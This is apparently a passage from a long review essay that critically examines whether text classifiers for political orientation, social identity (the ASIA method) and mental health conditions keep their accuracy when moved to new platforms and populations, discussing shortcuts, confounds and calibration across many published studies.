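A shortage of political words can't explain every failure. In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das compared three sources of almost entirely political text: speeches in the US Congress, articles from the liberal site Salon and the conservative site Townhall, and pages from the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia. Their main classifier used two-word phrases. Because political language changes quickly, they trained and tested it on texts from the same year. These are the average AUCs.

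| Trained on | Congress | Salon and Townhall | Wikis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The classifier works well within each source, but in four of the six transfers between sources it performs about as well as guessing. The best transfer is from Congress to the news sites. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because new phrases that appeared in both places typically reached Congress about two days earlier. A technique designed to help classifiers move between sources raised the score for this transfer only from 0.67 to 0.69.

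They also ran the three classifiers on text that the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators had added to pages about American politics. The three rankings from liberal to conservative were almost uncorrelated. The administrator whom the congressional classifier ranked as most liberal came 282nd and 487th in the other two. A researcher with only one of these classifiers would have had no sign that anything was wrong with its ranking.

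Yan and colleagues argue that this is concept shift, meaning that "Democrat or Republican" in Congress is a different distinction from "Salon or Townhall". As evidence, they mixed congressional speeches into the training data for the news sites. Once the training data included at least a tenth of the labelled news articles, adding the speeches made the classifier worse. Keeping only phrases common to both sources didn't help. If both sources reflected the same concept, I would expect the extra data to be harmless. But there were roughly ten times as many speeches as articles, so a simple classifier might have fitted the speeches better than the articles. A classifier could also learn each site's house style, which predicts the label without being political.

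### Later work on declared partisans

Classifiers have become much more accurate on people who declare a party. *Party Prediction for Twitter* tested text classifiers on users from the 2020 election whose profiles indicated a party, a group much like the active users of 2012. The best classifier reached about 98% accuracy, and about 95% when the test included users with less recorded activity.

The same study trained classifiers on politicians and ran them on these members of the public. Its method, label propagation, ignores the text and spreads known labels through a network of users. With a network of retweets, accuracy was 95.7% after training on politicians and 97.9% after training on the public. With a network of mentions, it was 58.2% after training on politicians and 92.0% after training on the public. A likely reason is that people mostly retweet politicians they agree with, but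 mention opponents as well as allies. Training on politicians can therefore work well when the network is built from retweets, at least for classifying declared partisans. The researchers dropped 70 users whose party they couldn't determine, and left independents and the apolitical for future work.

They also estimated how classification errors affect later research by swapping party labels at random in the retweet network and measuring how polarized it looked. At 66% accuracy, the lowest in their main survey of methods, the network appeared only about half as polarized as at 97%, the highest. A study using a classifier as weak as the one for modest users could therefore greatly underestimate polarization.

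Newer text classifiers still lose accuracy on unfamiliar sources. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) combined ten datasets of news, party platforms, podcast descriptions and politicians' tweets. The larger model had an F1 of 0.82 on the tweets when its training data included tweets from the same dataset, and 0.71 when it was trained only on the other nine datasets. Scores were generally lower on datasets with a centre class. Volf and Simko think centrist texts may be harder to classify, but choosing among three classes is also harder than choosing between two.

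### Language models and the people in the middle

Large language models can label a post without training on partisan accounts, and they do well when the post states a position. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 98% accuracy on one dataset and 84.5% on another. Inferring the writer's own politics is a different task, which some researchers now avoid. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) labels only the ideology a post expresses, and allows a "neutral" label. Such labels suit a study of what people read or write, but they don't show how the writer of a neutral post votes.

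Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tried to identify writers' party, including from posts about subjects other than politics. They studied 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were well received in r/Conservative or r/democrats. They removed the comments from those two subreddits and gave the rest to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which assigned a party to each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then classified each user by majority vote over the texts with the highest confidence.

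| Macro F1 of GPT-4o (guessing scores 0.5) | Debate.org | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single texts, all subjects | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Users, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Users, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Non-political posts contain evidence of a person's politics, and pooling that person's posts makes much better use of it. Posts about religion and science were informative, while those about sport, fashion and films were less so. However, Lee and colleagues say that their users are more willing than average to signal their politics, and that the results may not hold for the wider population.

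*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a group closer to ordinary users. The 1,384 participants came from several countries and had shared their Twitter names in a 2018 survey that did not select them for an interest in politics. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, received only the account name and could look up the profile and posts. The models inferred age, gender, social class and political orientation, and they got political orientation wrong most often. Choosing between liberal, moderate and conservative, GPT-4o was right more than half the time and o3 was not.

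Even GPT-4o's result may be less impressive than it sounds. "Moderate" combined three of the five survey answers, from somewhat liberal to somewhat conservative, so a program that always answered "moderate" might also have scored above 50%. But the survey was about seven years old, so some apparent errors may be correct classifications of people who had since changed their minds.

These tests therefore suggest that ordinary and moderate users are still hard to classify. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and o3 and may pick up weaker clues. Their accuracy still depends on how much a moderate's posts about football or films reveal about their politics, and the best results so far on such posts are for users who also post in partisan forums.

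## Can writing style alone show which group a person is writing as?

A post about football or films may contain no opinions for a classifier to use, but it still has a style. Writers on any subject choose between long and short words, "I" and "we", full stops and exclamation marks. If a group has a recognisable style, a classifier that ignores topic words might still work when the group's members write somewhere else. Koschate and colleagues built such a classifier using a method they call Automated Social Identity Assessment (ASIA). They tested it on a second platform and in an experiment, and the results strongly support transfer between communities.

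### Writing as a parent

ASIA is based on self-categorization theory from social psychology, which holds that the situation determines which of a person's many group memberships guides their behaviour at a given moment. Psychologists call that membership salient. A woman may write as a parent when she answers a question about teething and as a feminist an hour later. ASIA tries to detect which identity was salient when she wrote a text, rather than whether she is a parent.

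According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, language researchers usually assume that people write in fairly stable ways that reflect their personality or demographic group. Author profiling, which guesses traits such as age and gender from text, often relies on this assumption. Koschate and colleagues cite a toolkit that guessed such traits with about 80% accuracy from short texts such as chat messages, but they object that such classifiers treat a group's influence as constant.

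Asking people which identity is salient doesn't work well, because the question "Are you thinking of yourself as a parent?" can prompt the thought.

Koschate and colleagues chose parents and feminists because many people are both. This let them compare posts by the same people in two forums, so differences between the memberships couldn't explain the result. The test wouldn't have worked with Republicans and Democrats, since hardly anybody writes as a member of both parties.

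### Forty-four features and no topic words

The training posts came from two sections of the British parenting site Mumsnet, "Being a Parent" and "Feminism". The researchers labelled each post with the name of its section. They dropped posts of fewer than 25 words, about a quarter of the total, which left 461,371 posts by 18,031 people. Of them, 2,333 had posted in both sections.

The program LIWC, which counts words in preset categories, turned each post into 44 numbers, including average sentence length and the rates of pronouns, articles, tenses, swear words, emotion words and punctuation marks. Koschate and colleagues left out LIWC's topic categories, such as family and work, because words like "child" and "women" would have dominated the classifier.

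They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each feature. Long words, articles, semicolons, negations, swear words and words about causes counted towards "feminist". Exclamation marks, "he" and "she", words about time and positive emotion words counted towards "parent".

| Posts tested | AUC | What differs between the two classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mumsnet, the training posts | 0.92 | People, topic, readers and identity |
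| Mumsnet, people who used both sections | 0.76 | Topic, readers and identity |
| Reddit, people who used both forums | 0.71 | Topic, readers and identity |

The 0.92 is the classifier's score on its own training posts, so it doesn't measure performance on new text. Overfitting probably explains little of the drop to 0.76, because a model with 44 weights can't memorise much of the 100,000 posts used in each training run. More of the drop probably comes from removing differences between people. The second test also drew one post per person from each section, so frequent posters no longer dominated. People who use both sections may also have less distinctive styles than those who use only one. But these 2,333 people had also contributed posts to the training data, which may have made the test a little easier. The drop of 0.16 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of any one of these changes.

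The Reddit test is cleaner, using 2018 posts by 263 people who had written in both r/parenting and r/feminism. The posts were six years newer than the Mumsnet ones, and about half of Reddit's visitors were American. ASIA still reached an AUC of 0.71, a good result compared with the political classifiers, which did little better than guessing on a new source. Koschate and colleagues conclude that ASIA detects more than the writing habits of one forum.

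But two parenting forums share more than the identity of their members. Parents there may tell stories about a particular child, which need "he", "she" and words about time. Feminist forums may have more arguments about society, which need words about causes. The classifier could therefore be detecting stories and arguments, even without any topic words. The forums also have different readers. A post in r/parenting is mostly for parents, and audience design predicts that this alone will change its style. The forum tests can't separate writing as a parent from writing to parents.

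### The experiment

To separate the effect of identity from those of topic and audience, Koschate and colleagues recruited 43 people who were both parents and feminists, 41 of them women. Only four had used Mumsnet. The researchers randomly assigned 21 to think of themselves as parents and 22 as feminists. As a reminder of that identity, participants listed things that they and other parents (or feminists) do often, rarely, well and badly. Everyone then wrote short texts on the same three topics, knowing that only the researchers would read them. The researchers used the classifier trained on Mumsnet to predict which identity each writer had been assigned.

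| Topic | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Objectification of women | 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| Healthy mealtimes | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.85 |

The topic and readers were fixed, so neither can explain why the two groups wrote differently. This is the best evidence that identity itself affects style, but it isn't very precise. The lower ends of the intervals are barely above guessing, and the same 43 people wrote on all three topics, so the three rows are not independent.

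Koschate and colleagues also say that ASIA works irrespective of audience. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because every participant wrote for the same readers. Those readers were researchers rather than forum members, so the classifier still worked after one change of audience. But the participants had just spent several minutes thinking about what parents or feminists do, a reminder people don't get before replying to a news story.

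### Libertarians and entrepreneurs

*Social Identity Enactment Through Linguistic Style* (Cork, 2021) repeated most of these tests with a different pair of groups. This was part of a collaboration with Britain's National Crime Agency, which wanted to understand the users of illegal online markets. Cork trained an ensemble of decision trees on posts and comments from r/Libertarian and r/Entrepreneur, using only nine style features: the rates of "I" words, "we" words, "you" words, negations, long words, emotion words, time words, words about the future and tentative words.

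| Test | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Reddit posts held out of training | 0.83 |
| Reddit posts on similar subjects | 0.83 |
| People who used both subreddits | 0.78 |
| Forums of the Silk Road drug market | 0.65 |
| Experiment with 45 people | 0.71 |
| Larger experiment with 159 people | 0.56 |

Cork kept everyone in the third test out of the training data, which fixes one weakness of the Mumsnet study. The result of 0.78 isn't directly comparable with the Mumsnet study's 0.76, because Cork averaged each person's posts within a subreddit, and averages are easier to classify than single posts.

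For the test on similar subjects, Cork used a language model to convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its content. Cork then tested the classifier on posts that closely resembled a post from the other subreddit and trained it on the rest. The AUC didn't fall. Cork warns that this kind of model may match posts on accidental features, such as leftover web addresses, so some pairs may be less similar in subject than they appear. Even so, topic seems unlikely to explain most of the 0.83.

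The Silk Road result is weaker. Cork compared a forum where vendors discussed business with one about philosophy, economics and justice. The classifier recognised 69% of the vendors' posts but only 55% of the posts from the other forum. Cork suggests that the best threshold may differ between Reddit and the Silk Road, which could explain the uneven errors but not the fall in AUC, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The fall means that the classifier ranked posts less accurately, perhaps because drug vendors and members of r/Entrepreneur don't share much of an identity. Cork also suggests that the Silk Road's libertarians may have been more extreme than Reddit's.

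In the experiments, people who called themselves both libertarians and entrepreneurs wrote about a tax rate and about whether wisdom comes with age. The first experiment produced only 62 texts long enough to use, and the classifier labelled 40 of them correctly. For the second, Cork required at least 300 characters per answer and got 318 usable texts. The classifier was right on 58% of them, while always answering "libertarian" would have been right on 56%.

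Cork suggests that the minimum length made people write for the payment, or reminded them that they were participants in a study. Participants in the second experiment did find it slightly harder to think of themselves in the assigned identity. The difference between the experiments could also be due to chance. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.84 for the small experiment and 0.50 to 0.62 for the large one, so the true value could be about 0.6 in both. The Mumsnet classifier's experiment was about as small as Cork's first one, so its result might also shrink in a larger sample.

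If a formal requirement to write 300 characters can hide an identity, the method will work poorly on many ordinary posts. Short posts are also a problem because Cork's classifier needed at least 50 words, which alone excluded three-quarters of the posts and comments left after cleaning.

Some pairs of groups are probably easier to tell apart than others. *Collective self-understanding* (Cork, Everson and colleagues, 2022) compared the styles of 15 groups on Reddit and found four clusters: vocational, relational, collective action and stigmatised groups. The stigmatised groups had the least distinctive styles. Parents are a relational group and feminists a collective action group, so the original classifier had to separate two different types. Two political movements might be harder to separate. The study also found that the style of transgender forums became gradually more political over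 a decade, so a classifier for such a group could go out of date even if it were used only on the forum it was trained on.

### When the topic moves the score

Later experiments with the parent–feminist classifier had more participants, but they changed people's identity by changing the topic they wrote about. In one experiment in *Can we prevent social identity switches?* (Zinn, Koschate and colleagues, 2023), 375 people wrote first about being a parent and then about the statement "Women are still treated like sex objects". Their average score fell from 0.59 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 means "parent" and 0 means "feminist".

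Half of the participants had been offered a bonus to keep thinking of themselves as parents. They said they had mostly done so, and they used over five times as many family words as the others. Yet their style score was 0.41, almost identical to the others' 0.42. This counts in the method's favour, because extra mentions of children did not make a text look like a parent's.

Zinn and colleagues conclude that the topic made people switch identity involuntarily. But the results would be the same if participants kept thinking as parents and the classifier responded to the topic. People may need more negations and negative emotion words to write about objectification. Zinn and colleagues reply that the classifier had worked within each topic in the earlier experiment, but that experiment had 43 participants, and its interval for this topic starts at 0.52. The self-reports can't resolve this either,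 because participants had a financial reason to say that they had kept thinking as parents.

For someone who wants to use the classifier on another forum, the fact that scores can shift matters more than the cause. If a controversy about sexism breaks out in a parents' forum, the average score may shift towards "feminist" even though the members are the same. The researcher would need to compare posts on the same topic before concluding anything about identity.

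The classifier also needed adjusting before it could score these texts, because people who write three to five sentences on request use different proportions of words from people who post in a forum. In *Social identity switching*, Zinn, Lavric and colleagues (2025) used domain adaptation, a family of techniques for reducing the mismatch between source and target. They adapted the classifier with texts in which participants described what parents or feminists do. In the study that supplied those texts, the scores of a person's feminist and parent texts differed by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. In a second study, with new participants and no further adaptation, the average difference was 0.34, which gives an idea of how well an adapted classifier carries over to new people.

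If these differences follow a bell curve, about 79% of people in the first study had a higher "feminist" score when they wrote about feminists than when they wrote about parents, and about 63% did in the second. Guessing would give 50%. The second sample was more diverse, with 46% from South Africa and nearly a fifth who were not native speakers of English, which may explain some of the drop. The first figure was also inflated because the researchers had adapted the classifier to the same texts they scored. Neither figure separates the effect of identity from that of topic, since the two texts were about different subjects.

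### Scores in the middle

Koschate and colleagues recommend using the method to compare averages, such as those of two groups or of one group over time, and advise against interpreting the score of a single post or person. As an example, they followed 298 first-time mothers on Netmums, another British site, 51 of whom had reported depression or anxiety after the birth. Three months after the birth, 29 of these 51 and 144 of the other mothers were still posting. Posts by the 29 looked less like a parent's than posts by the 144. The difference was about half a standard deviation and just reached statistical significance.

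The researchers expected this, because earlier studies had found that mothers with depression identify less strongly as parents. But the classifier counts negative emotion words and negations towards "feminist". Depressed mothers may use more of both, which would lower their parent scores however strongly they felt like parents. Koschate and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way score can't show whether one identity became weaker or the other stronger.

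The same ambiguity affects research on extremist communities. In *Detecting Hybrid Social Identities*, Kordoni, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied eco-fascism, which combines environmentalism with far-right politics. They trained an ASIA classifier on one environmental and one far-right Reddit forum and got an AUC of 0.78. On a second pair of forums it scored 0.75, a small drop for new communities, though both pairs were on Reddit. The classifier correctly labelled 72% of the far-right posts and 63% of the environmental ones.

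Kordoni and colleagues then applied their classifier to three forums with eco-fascist content. On a scale from 0 for far-right to 1 for environmental, these forums averaged 0.41, 0.45 and 0.48. The far-right forums averaged 0.35 and 0.38, and the environmental ones 0.56 and 0.61. They interpret the intermediate scores as a sign that eco-fascists combine the styles of both groups.

That may be right, but a score near 0.5 can also mean that neither identity is salient. A cooking forum might also score 0.45, and the researchers report no such comparison. They did find that posts in the eco-fascist forums looked more environmental in environmental threads and more far-right in far-right threads. But the environmental threads contained only 15 comments, and the threads differed in topic as well as in supposed identity.

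### Posts for everybody

A mixed-audience forum adds identities that the classifier was not trained on. Koschate and colleagues give the example of an academic discussion forum, where people use long words. Long words count towards "feminist", and the classifier can only place posts on a scale between parent and feminist, with no category for academics. They therefore consider the method unsuitable where a third identity dominates, and also for news forums, where people may write as parents about one story and as taxpayers or football fans about the next. They accept some posts written as other identities, as long as one of the two trained identities clearly dominates.

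Adding more groups to the training data wouldn't necessarily help. According to self-categorization theory, people emphasise whatever distinguishes their group from the one they are comparing it with. Long words separate feminists from parents, but may not help separate feminists from academics. To recognise feminists among all other groups, a classifier would need a style unique to feminists. Koschate and colleagues doubt that every group has such a style, and expect that detecting one would take much more text per person.

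None of the ASIA studies described here measures accuracy on posts written for a mixed audience, including the 2025 study, whose participants wrote in an online survey. Such a test is difficult because researchers can't tell from a general forum's name which identity its members have in mind, so they lose the ready-made labels that made the method possible. They could instead repeat the original experiment with many more people, telling some that parents will read their texts, others that feminists will, and the rest that anybody might. If the scores depended more on the expected readers than on the assigned identity, the classifier would be of little use on public posts.

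## Do mental health classifiers work outside the posts they were trained on?

Mental health researchers face the same shortage of labels. Most of them train classifiers on people who post in a support community or write something like "I was diagnosed with depression". They hope the classifier will also recognise people who have a condition but never mention it online.

### Support forums and stated diagnoses

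*Mental Health Pandemic during the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2022) uses a training set of 42,614 posts from r/depression, all labeled as related to depression, and the same number from r/NoStupidQuestions, all labeled as unrelated. A classifier can separate the two groups by distinguishing personal troubles from idle questions. It might then flag a post about a divorce and miss a depressed person who asks why the sky is blue.

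A stated diagnosis is more informative about the author, but it is far from a clinical label. According to *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025), self-reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews. The choice of controls can also create shortcuts for a classifier. One Reddit dataset contains 135 users who had stated a diagnosis of depression and 752 controls, whom its developers picked from people who had posted recently, so the date of a user's latest post was a strong clue to the label. In *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018), a classifier given only the time of each user's latest post reached an F1 of 0.78. Labeling every user as depressed would have scored roughly 0.25.

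Some researchers try to rule out shortcuts by hiding the names of disorders. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, trained a logistic regression on 286,994 posts, half from anxiety subreddits and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit. Disorder terms appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others, yet masking them lowered the F1 of 89.3% by less than one point. This is a weak test because the classifier's 13 features measure sentiment, pronouns and text structure, not disorder terms. Two measures of words like "I" and "my" were enough for an F1 of 87.0%. Utsa interprets this as the self-focused attention that psychologists associate with anxiety. But people go to r/Anxiety to describe their own problems and to r/AskReddit to ask questions, so the classifier might also label a calm person's post about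 a household problem as anxious.

### Schizophrenia classifiers and real patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested such labels against clinical diagnoses. The researchers trained three schizophrenia classifiers on Twitter users, each with different positive examples. The first used followers of a schizophrenia charity's account, and the second used people who said they had been diagnosed. For the third, two psychiatrists read each person's statement along with the ten posts before and after it, and kept only those that seemed genuine. The features were frequent words and phrases and LIWC's psychological word categories.

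The researchers also recruited 88 patients with a diagnosis confirmed by clinicians and 55 healthy controls. They trained a fourth classifier on about 80% of these people and tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and nine controls.

| Training label | AUC within its own data | AUC on the 29 people | Patients recognised, of 20 | Controls wrongly flagged, of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
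| Follows the charity | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| States a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists find genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data did worst on patients. It ranked patients below healthy people more often than chance would easily explain. With so few people, guessing would usually score between 0.27 and 0.73, so the other two classifiers' results are indistinguishable from guessing.

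Its weights may explain this. "Mental health", "help", "thanks", "illness" and "stigma" all counted towards schizophrenia, while "I'm" and swear words counted against it. This pattern seems to describe people who campaign about mental health or care for somebody. The classifier mislabelled one healthy control whose posts included the phrase "mental screenshot of notes", and one patient's frequent swearing counted towards a healthy label. In the third classifier, "I'm" counted towards schizophrenia, so the effect of this feature depended on how the researchers had found the positive examples.

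Bad labels can't fully explain the results, though. The first three classifiers were trained on tweets, but about 99% of the posts from patients and their controls came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the two platforms' language was equivalent because the average word vectors were very similar, but averages can hide differences in the words a classifier relies on. The fourth classifier may also have used the presence of Facebook data as a shortcut, since 83% of the patients had shared it, compared with 58% of the controls. Labeling everyone who shared Facebook data as a patient would give an AUC of about 0.62.

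### From one depression dataset to another

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression classifiers were substantially less accurate when applied to a different platform from the one they were trained on. They also identified confounding factors that can make researchers overestimate performance. Such problems can arise even within one platform if two teams choose their depressed users and controls differently.

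Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, used three Reddit datasets to measure how well depression classifiers work outside the posts they were trained on. TRT compares members of r/depression with members of r/AskReddit. RSDD identifies users with depression by their stated diagnoses and leaves out posts from mental health subreddits. eRisk also uses stated diagnoses but keeps those posts.

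The team wanted to stop classifiers from using shortcuts. They wrote text patterns, such as "can't sleep", for each symptom in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that clinicians use to screen for depression. They collected matching posts, removed those in which the symptom was hypothetical, negated or somebody else's, and trained a separate classifier for each symptom. A second model then predicted whether a user was depressed from nine symptom scores per post, without access to the words. For comparison, they trained a model on the full output of BERT.

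| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, BERT | AUC, nine symptom scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRT | TRT | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Over the six transfers, the symptom scores average 0.83 and BERT averages 0.80. Within a dataset, the symptom scores average 0.88 and BERT 0.93. The symptom scores' advantage in transfer is modest and comes almost entirely from two of the six.

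The larger of these is from TRT to RSDD, where a topic shortcut should be least useful. BERT can separate r/depression from r/AskReddit by subject, but the depressed users in RSDD write about other things. BERT scores 0.66 on this transfer, 0.20 below what it reaches when trained on RSDD, although both datasets come from Reddit. When Nguyen and colleagues added one free score that the model could use for anything helpful in the training data, the AUC on this transfer dropped to 0.59.

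Symptom classifiers can also perform poorly on a new platform. Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, trained a classifier on 1,379 Reddit sentences labelled by a licensed psychologist. It reached a macro F1 of 0.93 on validation sentences. They then looked for depressive symptoms in 1.28 million tweets by people who had reported a diagnosis of ADHD or autism. Only 9% to 13% of the tweets flagged by their baseline pipeline contained a symptom.

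The figures of 0.93 and 0.13 measure different things, so the gap between them isn't a fall in performance. Every training sentence expressed some symptom, so the classifier had learned to tell symptoms apart but had never seen a text without any. A separate filter was supposed to remove texts without symptoms, but it let too many through. The researchers replaced it with a two-stage filter that included a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to check whether writers were describing their own recent symptoms. They also raised the thresholds. Precision rose to between 48% and 59%, with recall between 64% and 82%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because one author settled the labels for the 150 tweets in the check, and those tweets came from the samples the team had used to choose its settings.

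### Four models on Reddit and Twitter

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, examined calibration as well as ranking. They trained four models on 35,556 items from a public collection of posts from several social media sources, each labelled "normal", "depression", "anxiety" or "stress". They tested the models on 7,620 held-out posts from the collection, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. The models are small by current standards, with 82 to 125 million parameters. Two had already been trained to recognise emotions, one of them on the same corpus that supplied the Reddit comments.

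To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each model's predictions into ten bins by stated confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of posts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

| Model | AUC: held-out / Reddit / Twitter | Calibration error: held-out / Reddit / Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.984 / 0.645 / 0.596 | 0.060 / 0.229 / 0.506 |
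| RoBERTa | 0.987 / 0.637 / 0.603 | 0.056 / 0.221 / 0.514 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 / 0.685 / 0.611 | 0.058 / 0.208 / 0.542 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.985 / 0.703 / 0.605 | 0.059 / 0.196 / 0.499 |

Pall and Yadav describe these falls in AUC as losses of roughly 30% to 40%, which understates them because guessing already scores 0.5. BERT's advantage over guessing is 70% smaller on Reddit and 80% smaller on Twitter than on the held-out posts. Its recall for depression is 83 percentage points lower on Reddit, so it finds at most 17% of the Reddit comments labelled "depression".

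Some of this is hard to see from accuracy alone. On Reddit, the models are right 75% to 79% of the time, but about 81% of the comments are "normal", so a program that always answered "normal" would do better. On Twitter, RoBERTa is right only 46% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.514, so if it is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence is about 97%.

The researchers also listed the ten words that most influenced each model's score for each class. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the lists for the training collection and for Twitter had no word in common. The models' weights were the same on both platforms, so the lists differ because the posts contain different words. However, the researchers sampled only 200 posts per platform, and two samples from the same platform might also produce rather different lists. They also caution that their method of measuring influence doesn't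 always reflect how a model decides. The result is consistent with the models performing worse on Twitter because the words they relied on are missing there, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss that explains.

### Repairing confidence without repairing ranking

A simple correction called temperature scaling can often fix a model's overconfidence. Before a model outputs probabilities, it has a raw score z for each class. Temperature scaling divides all these scores by one number, T:

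probability of class c = exp(z_c / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the top class scores 6 points higher than each of the other three, which gives the model 99% confidence. Dividing the scores by T = 8 shrinks the lead to 0.75 and the confidence to 41%. The top class doesn't change, so every post keeps its label.

Pall and Yadav chose the temperature T separately for each model and platform, using 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 labelled tweets. The best values ranged from 3.1 to 9.5. On the remaining posts, the average calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.044, while AUC changed by less than 0.01 on average. They say that temperature scaling can't change the ranking of posts, but this is true only with two classes. With four, the order of two posts can change, and for one model the AUC rose by 0.033, which is still far too little to make up the loss.

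After this correction, predicted probabilities such as "40% likely to be depression" are about right on average. But an AUC of 0.6 is still too low for a moderator or clinician to use the classifier to decide whom to look at first.

The researchers then trained the models on the same labelled posts for three more epochs, or passes through the data. Mean AUC rose by 0.216, with scores ranging from 0.770 to 0.961. Calibration error fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. They ran this experiment only once per model and platform, so the exact gains are uncertain.

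### Emotions and diagnoses

The labels changed between training and testing, so differences in how people write on Reddit and Twitter may not fully explain why the models failed. The test datasets had emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions. Sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became "depression", fear and nervousness became "anxiety", and anger and annoyance became "stress". A comment expressing disappointment with a film would therefore count as depression. A classifier that had learned to recognise accounts of depression would be right to call the comment normal, but the test would record an error.

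Pall and Yadav checked whether their conversion caused the failure by grouping the labels in other ways. In the simplest version, the models only had to separate "normal" from everything else, and AUC still fell by 27% to 35% on Reddit and 35% to 39% on Twitter. The researchers attribute the failure to the platforms rather than the labels. The check rules out confusion between anxiety and stress as the main cause, but it can't rule out a change in what the labels mean, because every version still treats sadness as depression and anger as a mental health problem. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require human-annotated clinical labels on both platforms.

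The results of further training suggest that differences in what the labels mean matter a lot. GoEmotions-RoBERTa had trained on the Reddit corpus before it was trained on the mental health posts, yet it scored only 0.70 on the Reddit comments. Training on 625 labelled comments raised this to 0.93. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa, which had learned emotions from several datasets, went from 0.61 to 0.96 on Twitter after training on 286 tweets. So few tweets seem unlikely to teach a model the language of a platform, but they could plausibly teach a model that already recognises sadness that "depression" now means sadness. The mental health training may also have erased some of what these models had learned about emotions, in which case the extra labels would have helped to restore it.

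The training posts are also longer, averaging 118 words compared with 13.5 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets. The models process only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of any post, so the effective gap was smaller. Still, a 13-word comment has little room for the history of symptoms that many training posts contain. Retesting the models on held-out posts cut to 15 words would show how much AUC falls from length alone.

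The class proportions also changed, with depression making up 57% of the training collection, 30% of the tweets and 7% of the Reddit comments. This prevalence shift affects calibration much more than AUC, so the drop in AUC comes mainly from some mixture of differences in labels, length and language. This experiment can't determine how much each contributed.

### Patients in recent studies

Newer studies seldom test classifiers trained on social media against clinically confirmed labels. Even tests on a second platform are uncommon. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a systematic review of depression detection in which only eight studies combined data from several platforms.

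A test described as external validation may also involve only a small change from the training data. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) sets aside 24,000 posts from subreddits such as r/BPD, r/SocialAnxiety, r/travel and r/geopolitics. This tests whether a classifier can handle new disorders and new control topics, but a classifier could still do well by separating posts about personal distress from posts about travel. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* acknowledges that its external test used the same platform and the same kind of community labels, and lists people with clinician-validated diagnoses among the groups for whom performance remains unknown.

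The review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models to Screen for Depressive Disorders* concludes that text models can detect possible depression about as well as questionnaires like the PHQ-9. However, models that combined text and speech were clearly less accurate on external data. The review calls for population-based studies before anyone uses such tools in practice.

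Utsa compared Reddit posts with interview transcripts from 35 people. The abstract describes them as having diagnosed anxiety disorders, but the labels come from the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, on which 17 scored above the threshold. Nine of 12 features showed consistent differences in the two settings. If consistency means only that the differences had the same direction, at least nine of 12 would match by chance about 7% of the time, assuming the features are independent. Because Utsa compared the features one at a time, this comparison doesn't show how many of the 17 distressed people the Reddit classifier would have found.

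## Does a classifier that has learned one community's rules work in another?

Whether a comment breaks the rules can depend on the subreddit it is posted in, whereas whether a person has depression doesn't depend on the platform they use. Moderators of r/askscience remove personal anecdotes, which moderators of most other subreddits leave up. This is concept shift, because the same text has a different correct label in each community.

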